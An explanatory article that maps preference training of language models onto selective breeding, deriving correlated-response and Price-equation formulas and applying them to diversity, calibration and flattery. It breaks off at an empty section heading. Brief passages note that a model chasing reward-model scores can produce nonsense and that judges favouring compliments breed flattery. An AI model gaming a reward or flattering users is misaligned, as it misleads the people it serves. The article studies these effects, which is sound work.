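# Correlated side effects of preference optimization in language models

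## What does selective breeding have in common with preference training?

Selection for one trait tends to change others. Charles Darwin wrote in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that someone who keeps selecting domestic animals for any peculiarity will "almost certainly unconsciously modify other parts of the structure". (He changed "unconsciously" to "unintentionally" in the 1861 edition, according to Darwin Online's comparison of the book's six editions.) As examples, he noted that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth and that pigeons with short beaks have small feet. Darwin could name no cause beyond "mysterious laws" of correlation. Later breeders found equations that predict such changes.

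Preference optimization is also a form of selection. This stage of training makes a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, more likely to give responses that people approve of, but other things change at the same time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, through each stage of tuning. On story-writing prompts, a second language model rated the tuned models' stories higher than the untuned model's more than 97% of the time. The stories also became more alike. Sixteen stories by the untuned model on one prompt had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories, and after tuning that figure fell to about 2.6.

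Preference training may cause only part of this loss of variety. Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In one line of Olmo 3 models, this first stage removed 62% of the original variety in meaning, averaged over fifteen tasks, and the preference stage removed only a further 4 points. In a second line, trained on different data, the figures were 38% and 23 points. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that untuned models already converge on the preferred answers under certain prompts, which suggests that tuning amplifies an existing tendency. Not every model becomes less varied, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the text they should match.

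### How preference training works

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which teaches it to predict how a text continues. It makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" by continuing with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling out a quiz.

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Researchers call this distribution the policy, and each response a user sees is one sample from it. In preference optimization, the model generates several responses, a judge scores or compares them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The judge may be a person, another language model or a reward model, which is trained on people's judgments to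 score responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic recipe. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The usual reward model assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning. Only differences count: adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

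A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores too hard can end up producing nonsense. Most RLHF setups guard against this with a KL penalty. Training then maximizes

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, one draws responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of each one's new probability over its old one. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new policy favours responses that the starting policy almost never gave. The KL coefficient τ sets the price of moving, so its inverse, λ = 1/τ, serves as a measure of selection strength. (Many papers, and Lambert's book, write β for τ. Here β is reserved for a quantity from breeding theory.) Lambert adds that many setups for training models to reason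 now leave the penalty out.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses a fixed set of response pairs to train the model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting policy. Because the loss depends only on the gap between them, both probabilities can fall, with the rejected one falling further. Lambert describes this as one of the method's core problems. It matters for side effects because the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair.

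Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It grades each response by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive grade more likely. Developers often use GRPO where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but a reward model can also supply the scores.

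Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, much as a kennel's dogs don't change if the owner picks the best puppy of every litter but never breeds from it. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, which is about as close as the field comes to selective breeding.

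*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when rewards only mark an answer right or wrong, GRPO and fine-tuning by rejection sampling are special cases of a single procedure that increases a rescaled probability of answering correctly.

### Mean, variance and covariance

A small invented example introduces the statistics. A user is nervous about a presentation, and the model has four possible responses, each with a probability of 25%. The judge counts only practical tips. Some of the responses also compliment the user.

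| Response | Tips (the score) | Compliments | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 25% | 15% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| D | 2 | 2 | 25% | 35% |

The mean is the average, with each response weighted by its probability. Before training, it is 1 for both tips and compliments. The variance measures spread and is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0.5 for tips and 1 for compliments. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

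Covariance measures whether two quantities go together. To compute it, we multiply each response's signed distance from the mean in tips by its signed distance from the mean in compliments, then average the products. Response A, which is below average on both, and D, which is above average on both, each contribute +1. B and C have an average number of tips and contribute nothing. The covariance is 2/4, or 0.5. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is about 0.71 here.

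Now training moves ten percentage points from A to D. The mean number of tips rises from 1 to 1.2, as intended. The mean number of compliments also rises from 1 to 1.2, although the judge never looked at them. Geneticists call such a change a correlated response, and its size follows from the covariance. Dividing each response's new probability by its old one gives the weights 0.6, 1, 1 and 1.4, and the covariance of these weights with compliments is 0.2, exactly the rise. Had C contained the two compliments instead of D, the covariance would have been zero and the same training step would have left the average where it was. (That the rule holds for any reweighting, and for real language models, needs a proof, which comes later.)

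Selecting for one trait also changes traits that covary with it, whatever the reason, and we can't infer the reason from the covariance alone. From 1861, Darwin's book included a story about farmers in Florida who kept only black piglets. Their pigs ate a plant called paint-root, which made the hoofs drop off pigs of any other colour. By choosing pigs for their colour, the farmers also selected for resistance to the plant.

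### The correspondence

*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) described natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information, and named reinforcement learning among the subjects that a common theory might one day cover. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the idea that selection and learning share a formal structure directly to language models, treating each prompt-response pair as a member of a population. Preference training is more like breeding than natural selection in that somebody chooses the standard for selection.

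| Selective breeding | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Population of animals | Distribution of responses (the policy) |
| Fitness: how many offspring an animal leaves | Reward: the score a response receives |
| Trait, such as the length of a beak | Measured property of a response, such as its number of compliments |
| Average of the trait in the population | Trait level: average of the property over the policy's responses |
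| One generation | One training step |

Later sections test each line of this table, and some of the correspondences are less exact than they look. Strictly, the counterpart of fitness is the weight from the example, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, which depends on the training method and the KL penalty as well as the reward. Inheritance is simpler in the model than in livestock. A lamb resembles its parents imperfectly, but a response that the model gives again is the same text, with the same number of compliments. The match between a generation and a training step is weaker, because all responses depend on the same parameters and a training step therefore also changes the probability of responses that nobody sampled or scored.

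Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes it without the reward explicitly targeting it. Their example is the long-tailed widowbird, an African species whose breeding males have tail feathers about half a metre long. This example is doubtful because, in the 1982 field experiment they cite, males with extra feather glued to their tails had more success in mating, which suggests that females select for the tail itself. The pigeon's feet are a clearer example. It can also be unclear whether a language model's trait is a hitchhiker. If judges like compliments, their judgments select for a more flattering model, whatever the developers intended.

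### Three kinds of side effect

The number of compliments is a trait of a single response, because it can be counted in one text. Creativity is too, if it means how original a reader finds a given story. Training can raise or lower the average of such a trait, and the breeders' equations address this kind of side effect most directly.

Output diversity is different because no single response has it. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) prompted two model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, for a random digit in a hundred wordings, from playful to formal. The base models' distribution of digits depended on the wording, with one prompt producing mostly 7s and another strongly favouring 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the distribution was nearly the same whatever the wording, and it matched one that the base model had already produced. Preference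 training then made the most likely digits in that distribution even more likely. Nobody could detect this from one answer, since 7 is a valid random digit.

Responses can therefore become less varied even as each one improves, as the Olmo 3 stories suggest. Even in the example with four responses, one step lowers policy entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, from 1.39 to 1.35 nats. Entropy could only fall in that example because all four responses started out equally likely. If a policy initially favoured a bad response, selection might at first make its responses more varied.

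Calibration is a relation between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of its questions and 50% on the rest, and is perfectly calibrated, getting 90% and 50% of them right. After training, it states the same confidences but answers 70% correctly in both groups. Average confidence and average accuracy are both still 70%, and the spread of stated confidence hasn't changed. But the confidence no longer helps a user tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, has risen from 0 to 20 percentage points.

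## How do breeders predict side effects, and how well?

In the example with four responses, a single covariance was enough to work out how far the compliments would rise. Prediction is harder in breeding because parents pass on only part of what sets them apart. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or a good pasture, but only the effect of her genes can pass to her calves.

### The breeder's equation

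The selection differential, S, measures how choosy the breeder has been. It is the average of the animals chosen as parents minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the next generation's average minus that same starting average. The breeder's equation connects the two:

R = h²S

Here h² is the heritability, V_A/V_P. V_P is the total variance in a trait among the animals, and V_A, the additive genetic variance, is the part that comes from genes whose effects add up. V_A excludes effects that depend on a particular combination of genes, because reproduction breaks up the combinations.

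G. A. Clayton and colleagues tested the equation on the number of abdominal bristles in fruit flies, an experiment described in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Genetically Variable Traits Change in Response to Selection*. The flies averaged 35.3 bristles, and the group had already estimated the heritability at 0.52, partly from how closely offspring resembled their parents. They then bred from flies that averaged 40.6, a selection differential of 5.3. They expected a gain of 2.8, which would bring the next generation's average to 38.1, and the actual average was 37.9.

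Breeders also use the equation to calculate heritability from the results of past selection. If a herd averages 80 litres of milk a week, the chosen cows 120 and their daughters 100, the heritability must have been 20/40, or 0.5. Geneticists call this the realized heritability. It describes past selection and becomes a forecast only when someone applies it to the next generation.

### From one trait to two

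To predict what happens to a second trait, we replace the genetic variance by the genetic covariance between the two traits:

selected trait: R₁ = S₁ × V_A1 / V_P1

other trait: CR₂ = S₁ × cov_A / V_P1

CR stands for correlated response. Textbooks usually write the second line in standardized units:

CR₂ = i h₁ h₂ r_g σ_P2

The selection intensity, i, is the selection differential measured in standard deviations of the first trait, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_P2 is the standard deviation of the second trait. The genetic correlation, r_g, is the genetic covariance divided by the product of the two genetic standard deviations. Its sign determines whether the second trait rises or falls.

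In cattle, the genetic correlation between milk yield and butterfat percentage is about −0.38. Breeding from the best 40% of animals gives a selection intensity (i) of roughly 1. If both traits had a heritability of 0.5, one generation of selection for yield would lower butterfat percentage by 1 × 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.19 standard deviations. In chickens, body weight has a genetic correlation of 0.42 with egg weight and −0.17 with egg production, so a breeder who selects for heavy birds should expect larger eggs and fewer of them.

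The correlation that a farmer can see in the herd may point the wrong way. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for it:

r_P = h₁h₂r_g + e₁e₂r_e

where r_e is the correlation due to the environment and each e is √(1 − h²). Suppose that good feed makes cows both more productive and more fertile (r_e = 0.4), but that genes for high yield tend to reduce fertility (r_g = −0.4). With heritabilities of 0.25, the visible correlation is −0.1 + 0.3, or +0.2. The best milkers are then also the more fertile cows, and yet breeding from them lowers the herd's fertility.

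### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

Two arrangements of genes can produce the same genetic correlation. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. For instance, genes that raise growth hormone levels make people taller and give them larger hands.

The other is linkage disequilibrium, in which separate genes affect the two traits, but particular variants of those genes occur together more often than they would by chance. This can happen when the genes are close to each other on a chromosome, because offspring then tend to inherit the variants together.

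When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, so variants inherited together can be passed on separately. If c is the probability that the variants of two genes are separated, random mating multiplies their association by 1 − c in every generation. For genes on different chromosomes, c is 0.5, and only about 3% of the association remains after five generations. For close neighbours with c = 0.01, it takes 69 generations to lose half. A correlation caused by a pleiotropic gene doesn't decay this way, because the same gene affects both traits.

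Either one gene or two neighbouring genes could explain Darwin's story of the black pigs in Florida, if the story is true. If one gene made the pigs black and also protected them from paint-root, farmers could go on choosing by colour forever. If two neighbouring genes were responsible, black piglets without the protection would eventually turn up.

### Lande's equation

Real selection usually acts on many traits at the same time. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to cover them:

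Δz̄ = Gβ

The left side lists the changes in the trait averages. G is a table with the additive genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Each entry of the selection gradient β is one trait's effect on relative fitness (fitness divided by the population's average) with the other traits held constant. To find the change in one trait, we multiply each entry in its row of G by the matching entry of β and add up the products.

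Take two traits with genetic variances of 1.0 and 0.5 and a covariance of −0.4. The breeder selects only for the first, so β = (0.5, 0).

First trait: 1.0 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × 0 = 0.50

Second trait: (−0.4) × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.20

The target rises by 0.50, and the second trait falls by 0.20 although it makes no difference to which animals breed.

A trait can also stay the same on average under selection. If the breeder favours the second trait as well, with β = (0.5, 0.4), the direct gain of 0.20 cancels the loss and its average doesn't change. So nobody can infer β from the changes in the averages without knowing G. Breeders use this cancellation in selection indices, which score animals on several traits together.

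### The Price equation

Both Lande's equation and the breeder's equation depend on assumptions about inheritance. George Price found a more general statement in the early 1970s that needs none. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by sorting a population into types. Type i has frequency qᵢ and trait value zᵢ. After selection, a fraction qᵢ′ of the descendants come from type i, and their average trait value is zᵢ′. The change in the population's average is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ splits it in two:

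Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of selection, because it depends only on which types left more descendants. It equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. The second sum covers all differences between descendants and their ancestors.

In Clayton's flies, the selection term was +5.3, because the chosen parents had 5.3 more bristles than average. The transmission term was −2.7, because their offspring had 2.7 fewer bristles than the parents. The two terms add up to +2.6, which is the rise in the average from 35.3 to 37.9.

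This holds for any organism because it is only algebra. Critics such as Martin Nowak have called the equation a tautology. Frank accepts the word, which he had used himself, and answers that much of mathematics is finding useful ways to rewrite the same quantity. He also grants that the equation in its most abstract form can't follow a population through several rounds of selection. That requires the fitnesses and the rule of inheritance for each round.

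Alan Robertson, an animal geneticist in Edinburgh, had already used a special case in the 1960s. His covariance theorem replaces the trait by its breeding value, the summed effects of the genes an animal carries:

response = cov(breeding value, relative fitness)

The transmission term drops out if offspring inherit, on average, the mean of their parents' breeding values. Lande's equation then follows if relative fitness is a linear function of the traits, with slopes β, plus random variation unrelated to the genes. To get the covariance of one trait's breeding value with fitness, we multiply its covariance with each trait by that trait's slope and add up the products. The sum is the first trait's entry in Gβ.

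A breeder who estimates Robertson's covariance can't tell whether selection acted on the trait itself or on something correlated with it (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). Lande's version separates the two, but it covers only measured traits.

### Finding out what selection acted on

Breeders know what they selected for. Biologists who study wild animals have to infer it, and in 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to do so with multiple regression. One measures several traits on each animal, records its fitness (for example, whether it survived), and fits

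relative fitness = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + error

The slopes are the selection gradients. The method requires no genetic information, because selection within a generation acts directly on the animals' traits.

According to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023), the gradients in Lande and Arnold's two examples were surprisingly steep. In house sparrows caught in a winter storm, selection favoured smaller birds, with gradients between −0.27 and −0.52 per standard deviation of the traits related to size. In bugs that a storm had left on the shore of Lake Michigan, the gradient was −0.74 for wing length and +0.58 for the thorax. *Selection on multiple characters*, a set of University of Connecticut lecture notes, points out that bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings, so in the averages the harm from the wings hid the benefit of the thorax.

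Regression can also show that selection did not act directly on a trait that changed. During a drought in 1977, most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major died, and the survivors were larger in every trait that researchers had measured. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* reports that the regression gradients showed selection for heavier bodies and deeper beaks but not for longer beaks, which were probably a side effect of selection on the other traits.

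All of this depends on including the right traits in the regression. Suppose body size affects survival with a gradient of 0.5, tail length has no effect, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.8, with both measured in standard deviations. Survivors will have tails 0.4 standard deviations longer than average. A regression on both traits correctly gives 0.5 for size and 0 for tail length. If nobody measured size, a regression on tail length alone gives 0.4, and a larger sample makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

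The missing variable need not be a body part, or even heritable. Well-fed males may both grow longer tails and win more mates, which would make selection seem to favor long tails even if tail length had no effect on mating. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw made this criticism in 1987, in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*. According to Svensson, they advised treating any estimated gradient as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment. Gluing feathers onto widowbirds' tails was such an experiment. For the finches, the supporting evidence was that birds with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds.

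### Side effects in farm animals

Breeders have selected livestock strongly for decades, with large effects. Dutch broiler chickens grew 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 grams a day in 1996. Better feed and housing contributed, but one group of researchers attributed 85 to 90% of the increase in broilers' body weight to genetic selection. Rauw and colleagues gathered more than a hundred references on what else had changed in chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows.

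One comparison looked at a commercial broiler strain from 1991 and a randomly bred line dating from 1957. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of the 1991 birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the 1957 line. A cartilage defect of the leg bone affected 47.5% of the 1991 birds and 1.2% of the 1957 line. But the two strains had different ancestors, so selection for growth may not explain all of the difference.

Experiments that start a selected line and a control line from the same stock avoid that problem, and even a separate unselected control helps to rule out changes in feed or housing. Nestor and colleagues compared turkeys selected for weight at 16 weeks with a control line that bred at random. An outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, killed 11.8% of the heavy line and 1.6% of the control line. When the researchers exposed birds to another bacterium, *Pasteurella multocida*, 72.1% of the heavy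 line and 43.6% of the control line died. In a Canadian pig breed, boars selected for lean growth gained 861 grams a day, compared with 777 for unselected boars. Of the selected boars, 41.5% had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of the unselected boars. The effect was smaller in females.

Results for dairy cows are less consistent. After one twenty-year experiment, selected cows gave 10,814 kg of milk per lactation, compared with 6,912 kg for unselected cows. The selected cows first came into heat 66 days after calving, compared with 43 days for the others, but this comparison included only twenty animals. Two larger experiments, with 1,056 Jerseys and 187 Holsteins, found no significant difference in the time to first heat, although the difference in milk yield between selected and unselected lines was also smaller. The selected Jerseys did take longer to conceive, 110 days instead of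 99.

Why are so many of these side effects bad? Rauw and colleagues point to limited resources. An animal that puts more of its energy into growth or milk has less left for coping with disease and stress. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* adds that better feeding can relieve the conflict for a while, until resources run short again. On this account a genetic correlation may depend partly on how the farmer keeps the animals. That could help to explain a trend in the dairy literature, where data from before 1970 show little or no association between yield and poor fertility and later data show one more often. (Changes in how farmers manage their best milkers could produce the same trend.)

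The livestock evidence leaves little doubt that selecting for production can harm other traits. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because Rauw and colleagues looked specifically for undesirable effects. Most of their comparisons were also between selected and unselected animals, with no check of the difference against a forecast. Breeders have still acted on the problem. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch platform for agricultural knowledge, selection has shifted since about 2000 from mainly milk production towards health and reproduction.

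### The farm foxes

The best-known story about correlated responses rests on weaker evidence. In the late 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dimitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and selected those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. In the usual telling, within ten generations wild foxes came to crave human attention and also developed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Darwin had noticed similar traits in many domestic animals, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. The foxes seemed to prove that selection for tameness produces it.

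*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. Breeders there had deliberately selected for white markings. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes, and in 1928 a Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. Mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes was all of Canadian origin. The paper also collects the frequencies of the famous traits in Belyaev's selected foxes and in unselected ones.

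| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |

The foxes' Canadian origin shows that breeding for tameness did not create new traits in a wild animal. A correlated response is still possible, since it works on variation that is already there, and white patches ended up twelve times as common in the selected foxes. But both populations descended from few animals, and in small populations the frequency of a gene can change a great deal by chance (genetic drift). If the patches and tameness share genes, the tamer foxes within the selected population should also have more white. Lord and colleagues found no data on that. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and tameness were not associated.

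Curled tails may simply be part of the friendly behaviour, not a separate trait, since foxes raise their tails when they are excited.

A popular theory of the syndrome relies on pleiotropy. Neural crest cells migrate through the early embryo and form pigment cells, much of the face and part of the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. In 2014 Wilkins and colleagues proposed that selection for tameness favours animals with slightly weaker development of these cells. Smaller adrenal glands would make the animals less fearful, and white patches and shorter snouts would follow as by-products.

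Lord and colleagues object that there may be no syndrome for this theory to explain. They count a trait as part of the syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and occurs more often in tamer individuals. No trait from the fox experiment met all three conditions in any species they examined. Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that these criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share, such as smaller brains. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the brain-size comparisons use the wrong wild relative. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses.

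The strict criteria seem right for a claim about what selection for tameness causes. The third is the most informative because it would distinguish a shared gene from an accident of ancestry. Wright and colleagues defend a looser claim, that domestic animals resemble each other, which could be true for many reasons. The neural crest theory may still hold for some species, but the fox evidence doesn't establish it.

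### How good are the forecasts?

Under the formula for correlated responses, selecting for trait 1 should move trait 2 as far, in standardized units, as selecting for trait 2 moves trait 1, because both responses depend on the same covariance. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, found that many experiments lacked this symmetry. In one, Douglas Falconer had selected mice for growth on a rich diet in one line and on a poor diet in another, and had measured each line on both diets. Each line's results imply a genetic correlation between growth on the two diets. The two estimates agreed closely over the first four generations (0.67 and 0.65) but not over generations 5 to 13 (1.25 and −0.02). A correlation can't exceed 1, so the starting values no longer described the mice.

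Predictions were more accurate in some experiments. In fruit flies selected for wing or thorax length, the genetic correlation estimated beforehand agreed well with the one later found in the selected lines.

Bohren and colleagues used algebra and a computer model of nine generations to see how the symmetry fails. In one run, a variant of gene B raises both traits, while a variant of gene C raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2. Both variants start at a frequency of 20%, and their effects are equal in size. The two genes' contributions to the genetic covariance therefore cancel, so the formula predicts no side effect in either direction.

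In the model, selection for trait 1 spreads both variants at the same pace, so their effects on trait 2 continue to cancel. Selection for trait 2 spreads B's variant and makes C's rarer. Starting from 20%, B's variant can gain up to 80 percentage points, and its rise speeds up as it approaches 50%. C's variant can lose only 20 points, and its decline slows as it becomes rarer. B's frequency therefore changes more than C's, and by the ninth generation trait 1 has risen by 0.77 standard deviations, although the original genetic correlation was zero.

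Selection also changes covariances easily, for a related reason. Suppose some genes contribute +10 to a covariance and others −8, for a total of 2. If selection reduces the first group's contribution to 9, the covariance halves. A variance that draws on the same genes falls only from 18 to 17, because all the contributions are positive. Bohren and colleagues concluded that a forecast of a correlated response goes out of date much sooner than a forecast for the selected trait, and that breeders would have to remeasure the covariances every generation. Their model has only four genes, and the asymmetry still develops with more genes but takes more generations.

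Half a century of further experiments has produced a similar ranking. Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020) summarize earlier reviews in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II Quantitative genetics* and warn that results vary between organisms and traits. Quantitative genetics convincingly predicts the short-term response of a single selected trait, and it predicts at least the direction of correlated responses. When selection acts on several traits together, the results are complex and sometimes inconsistent with theory.

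Their own experiment was one of the failures. The team started from 100 wild medaka, a small Japanese fish, and for six generations bred one line from the largest fish, one from the smallest, and a control line without regard to size. Only fish that had matured by about 75 days could breed, so selection also favoured early maturity in all three lines. Fish in the large line ended up about 1.2 mm, or 6%, longer than those in the control line, and nearly all of that gain came within the first two generations. The small line did not shrink, and early maturity did not become more common despite the selection for it.

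Le Rouzic and colleagues estimated genetic variances and covariances from the pedigree and measurements of 5,285 fish, far more data than most breeders have. Their best-fitting model contained no genetic covariance between size and maturity that could have limited the small line's response to selection. They also considered drift, inbreeding, natural selection against small fish and genetic correlations with unmeasured traits, but could not attribute the failure to any one of them.

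## Does the same mathematics apply to a language model?

The Price equation is simpler for language models than for cattle because a repeated response is an exact copy, whereas breeders have to estimate how much of an advantage passes from parents to offspring.

### One training step

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability of response y before the step, π′(y) its probability afterwards, and ω(y) = π′(y)/π(y) the ratio of the two. (These ratios were the weights in the example with compliments.) Let z(y) be the amount of some trait in the response, and z′(y) the amount after the step, in case that changes too. With π as the old frequencies and πω as the new ones, Frank's version of the Price equation becomes

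Δz̄ = Σ(πω − π)z + Σπω(z′ − z)

The new probabilities add up to 1, so ω averages 1 under the old policy. That makes the first sum the covariance of ω and z:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E[ω(z′ − z)]

where E stands for the average under the old policy. Soubki and colleagues derive the equation in this form. It needs one condition, that the old policy gives at least some probability to every response the new one can produce. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, although software that discards unlikely words during sampling can break the condition.

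The second term is the transmission term, which is why Clayton's flies inherited only half of their parents' advantage. For a fixed property of the text, such as its length, z′ equals z and the term is zero. The term can matter for traits measured inside the model, because the same text may produce different internal activity after the parameters change. It also matters for traits that depend on the policy, such as how improbable a response is under it. Policy entropy is an average of such a trait, so a covariance with ω doesn't fully account for changes in it.

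### Where KL-penalized training leads

Nobody knows ω before the step. A forecast needs a rule that gives the new probabilities in advance, and the KL penalty supplies one. For each prompt, training maximizes

J = Σπr − τ Σπ log(π/π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r the reward. Consider the policy

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z

with λ = 1/τ and Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = τ log(π_λ/π₀) + τ log Z. If we put this expression for r into J, the terms with π₀ cancel:

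J = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the optimum. This policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 2.

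To see what happens to a trait, we increase λ slightly. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward r̄, so each probability changes at the rate π_λ(r − r̄). Multiplying by the trait and adding up gives

dz̄/dλ = Σπ_λ(r − r̄)z = Cov(z, r)

The average level of a trait rises if the trait correlates positively with reward and falls if it correlates negatively. Average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward, so it stops rising once all the remaining responses have the same score.

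The covariance must be computed over responses to the same prompt. Suppose half of a model's prompts ask for poems and half ask for facts. The poems average 200 words and score 2 points, the factual answers average 50 words and score 0, and length is independent of score within each prompt. Pooling all the responses gives a covariance of 75 between length and reward, which would predict 75 extra words at λ = 1. But the average length stays at 125 words, because training doesn't change the prompts, and dividing by Z cancels any bonus shared by every response to a prompt. The covariance for a whole policy is therefore the average of the covariances for each prompt.

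Lande's equation follows if the reward is linear in the measured traits, meaning a constant for each prompt, plus β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ and so on, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the traits. The covariance with reward then splits up into

dz̄/dλ = Pβ

where P is the table of variances and covariances among the traits. Lande needed G, the heritable part of that table, and biologists need pedigrees or selection experiments to estimate it. For text the two tables are the same, so a researcher only has to sample responses and measure them.

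Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, reach the same formula through an economic analogy, in which β is the set of prices a reward model pays for features such as headings and lists, and the policy is a firm that supplies them. They also found that the features' effects on the score don't simply add up. Removing headings and bold type from a response lowered its score by 0.17 standard deviations on average and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing all three lowered it by 0.49. A fixed price for each feature would miss this interaction, but Cov(z, r) would capture it because it uses the whole reward and makes no assumption about the reward's shape.

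### Four responses

Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt, and a judge gives each safe response 1 point and each unsafe response 0, regardless of originality.

| Response | Reward | Original? | Starting probability | At λ = 1 | Limit for large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe, plain | 1 | No | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.80 |
| B: safe, original | 1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.20 |
| C: unsafe, plain | 0 | No | 0.20 | 0.108 | 0 |
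| D: unsafe, original | 0 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.161 | 0 |

At the start, 40% of responses are original and 50% are safe. If the two were unrelated, 20% would be both original and safe, but only 10% are, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The first-order forecast for the share of original responses at λ = 1 is therefore 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Adding the probabilities of B and D gives the exact value, 0.308.

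In Lande's form, safety has a variance of 0.25, originality has a variance of 0.24, their covariance is −0.10, and β = (1, 0). Pβ is then (0.25, −0.10), so safety rises by 0.25 and originality falls by 0.10 for each unit of λ.

The straight-line forecast gets worse with stronger selection. At λ = 2 it gives 0.20, against a true value of 0.248, and at λ = 5 it gives −0.10, which is impossible for a proportion. The covariance changes as selection proceeds, a problem Bohren and colleagues warned about for genetic covariances. By λ = 1 it has shrunk to −0.079, because fewer unsafe responses are left to remove.

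Average originality never falls below 0.20, because A and B have the same reward and the optimum keeps them at their original odds of four to one however strong the selection. The probability of response B, which is both safe and original, doubles in the limit, while average originality halves. The loss comes entirely from the starting policy, in which most original responses happened to be unsafe, and not from any conflict between safety and originality.

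### An account or a forecast?

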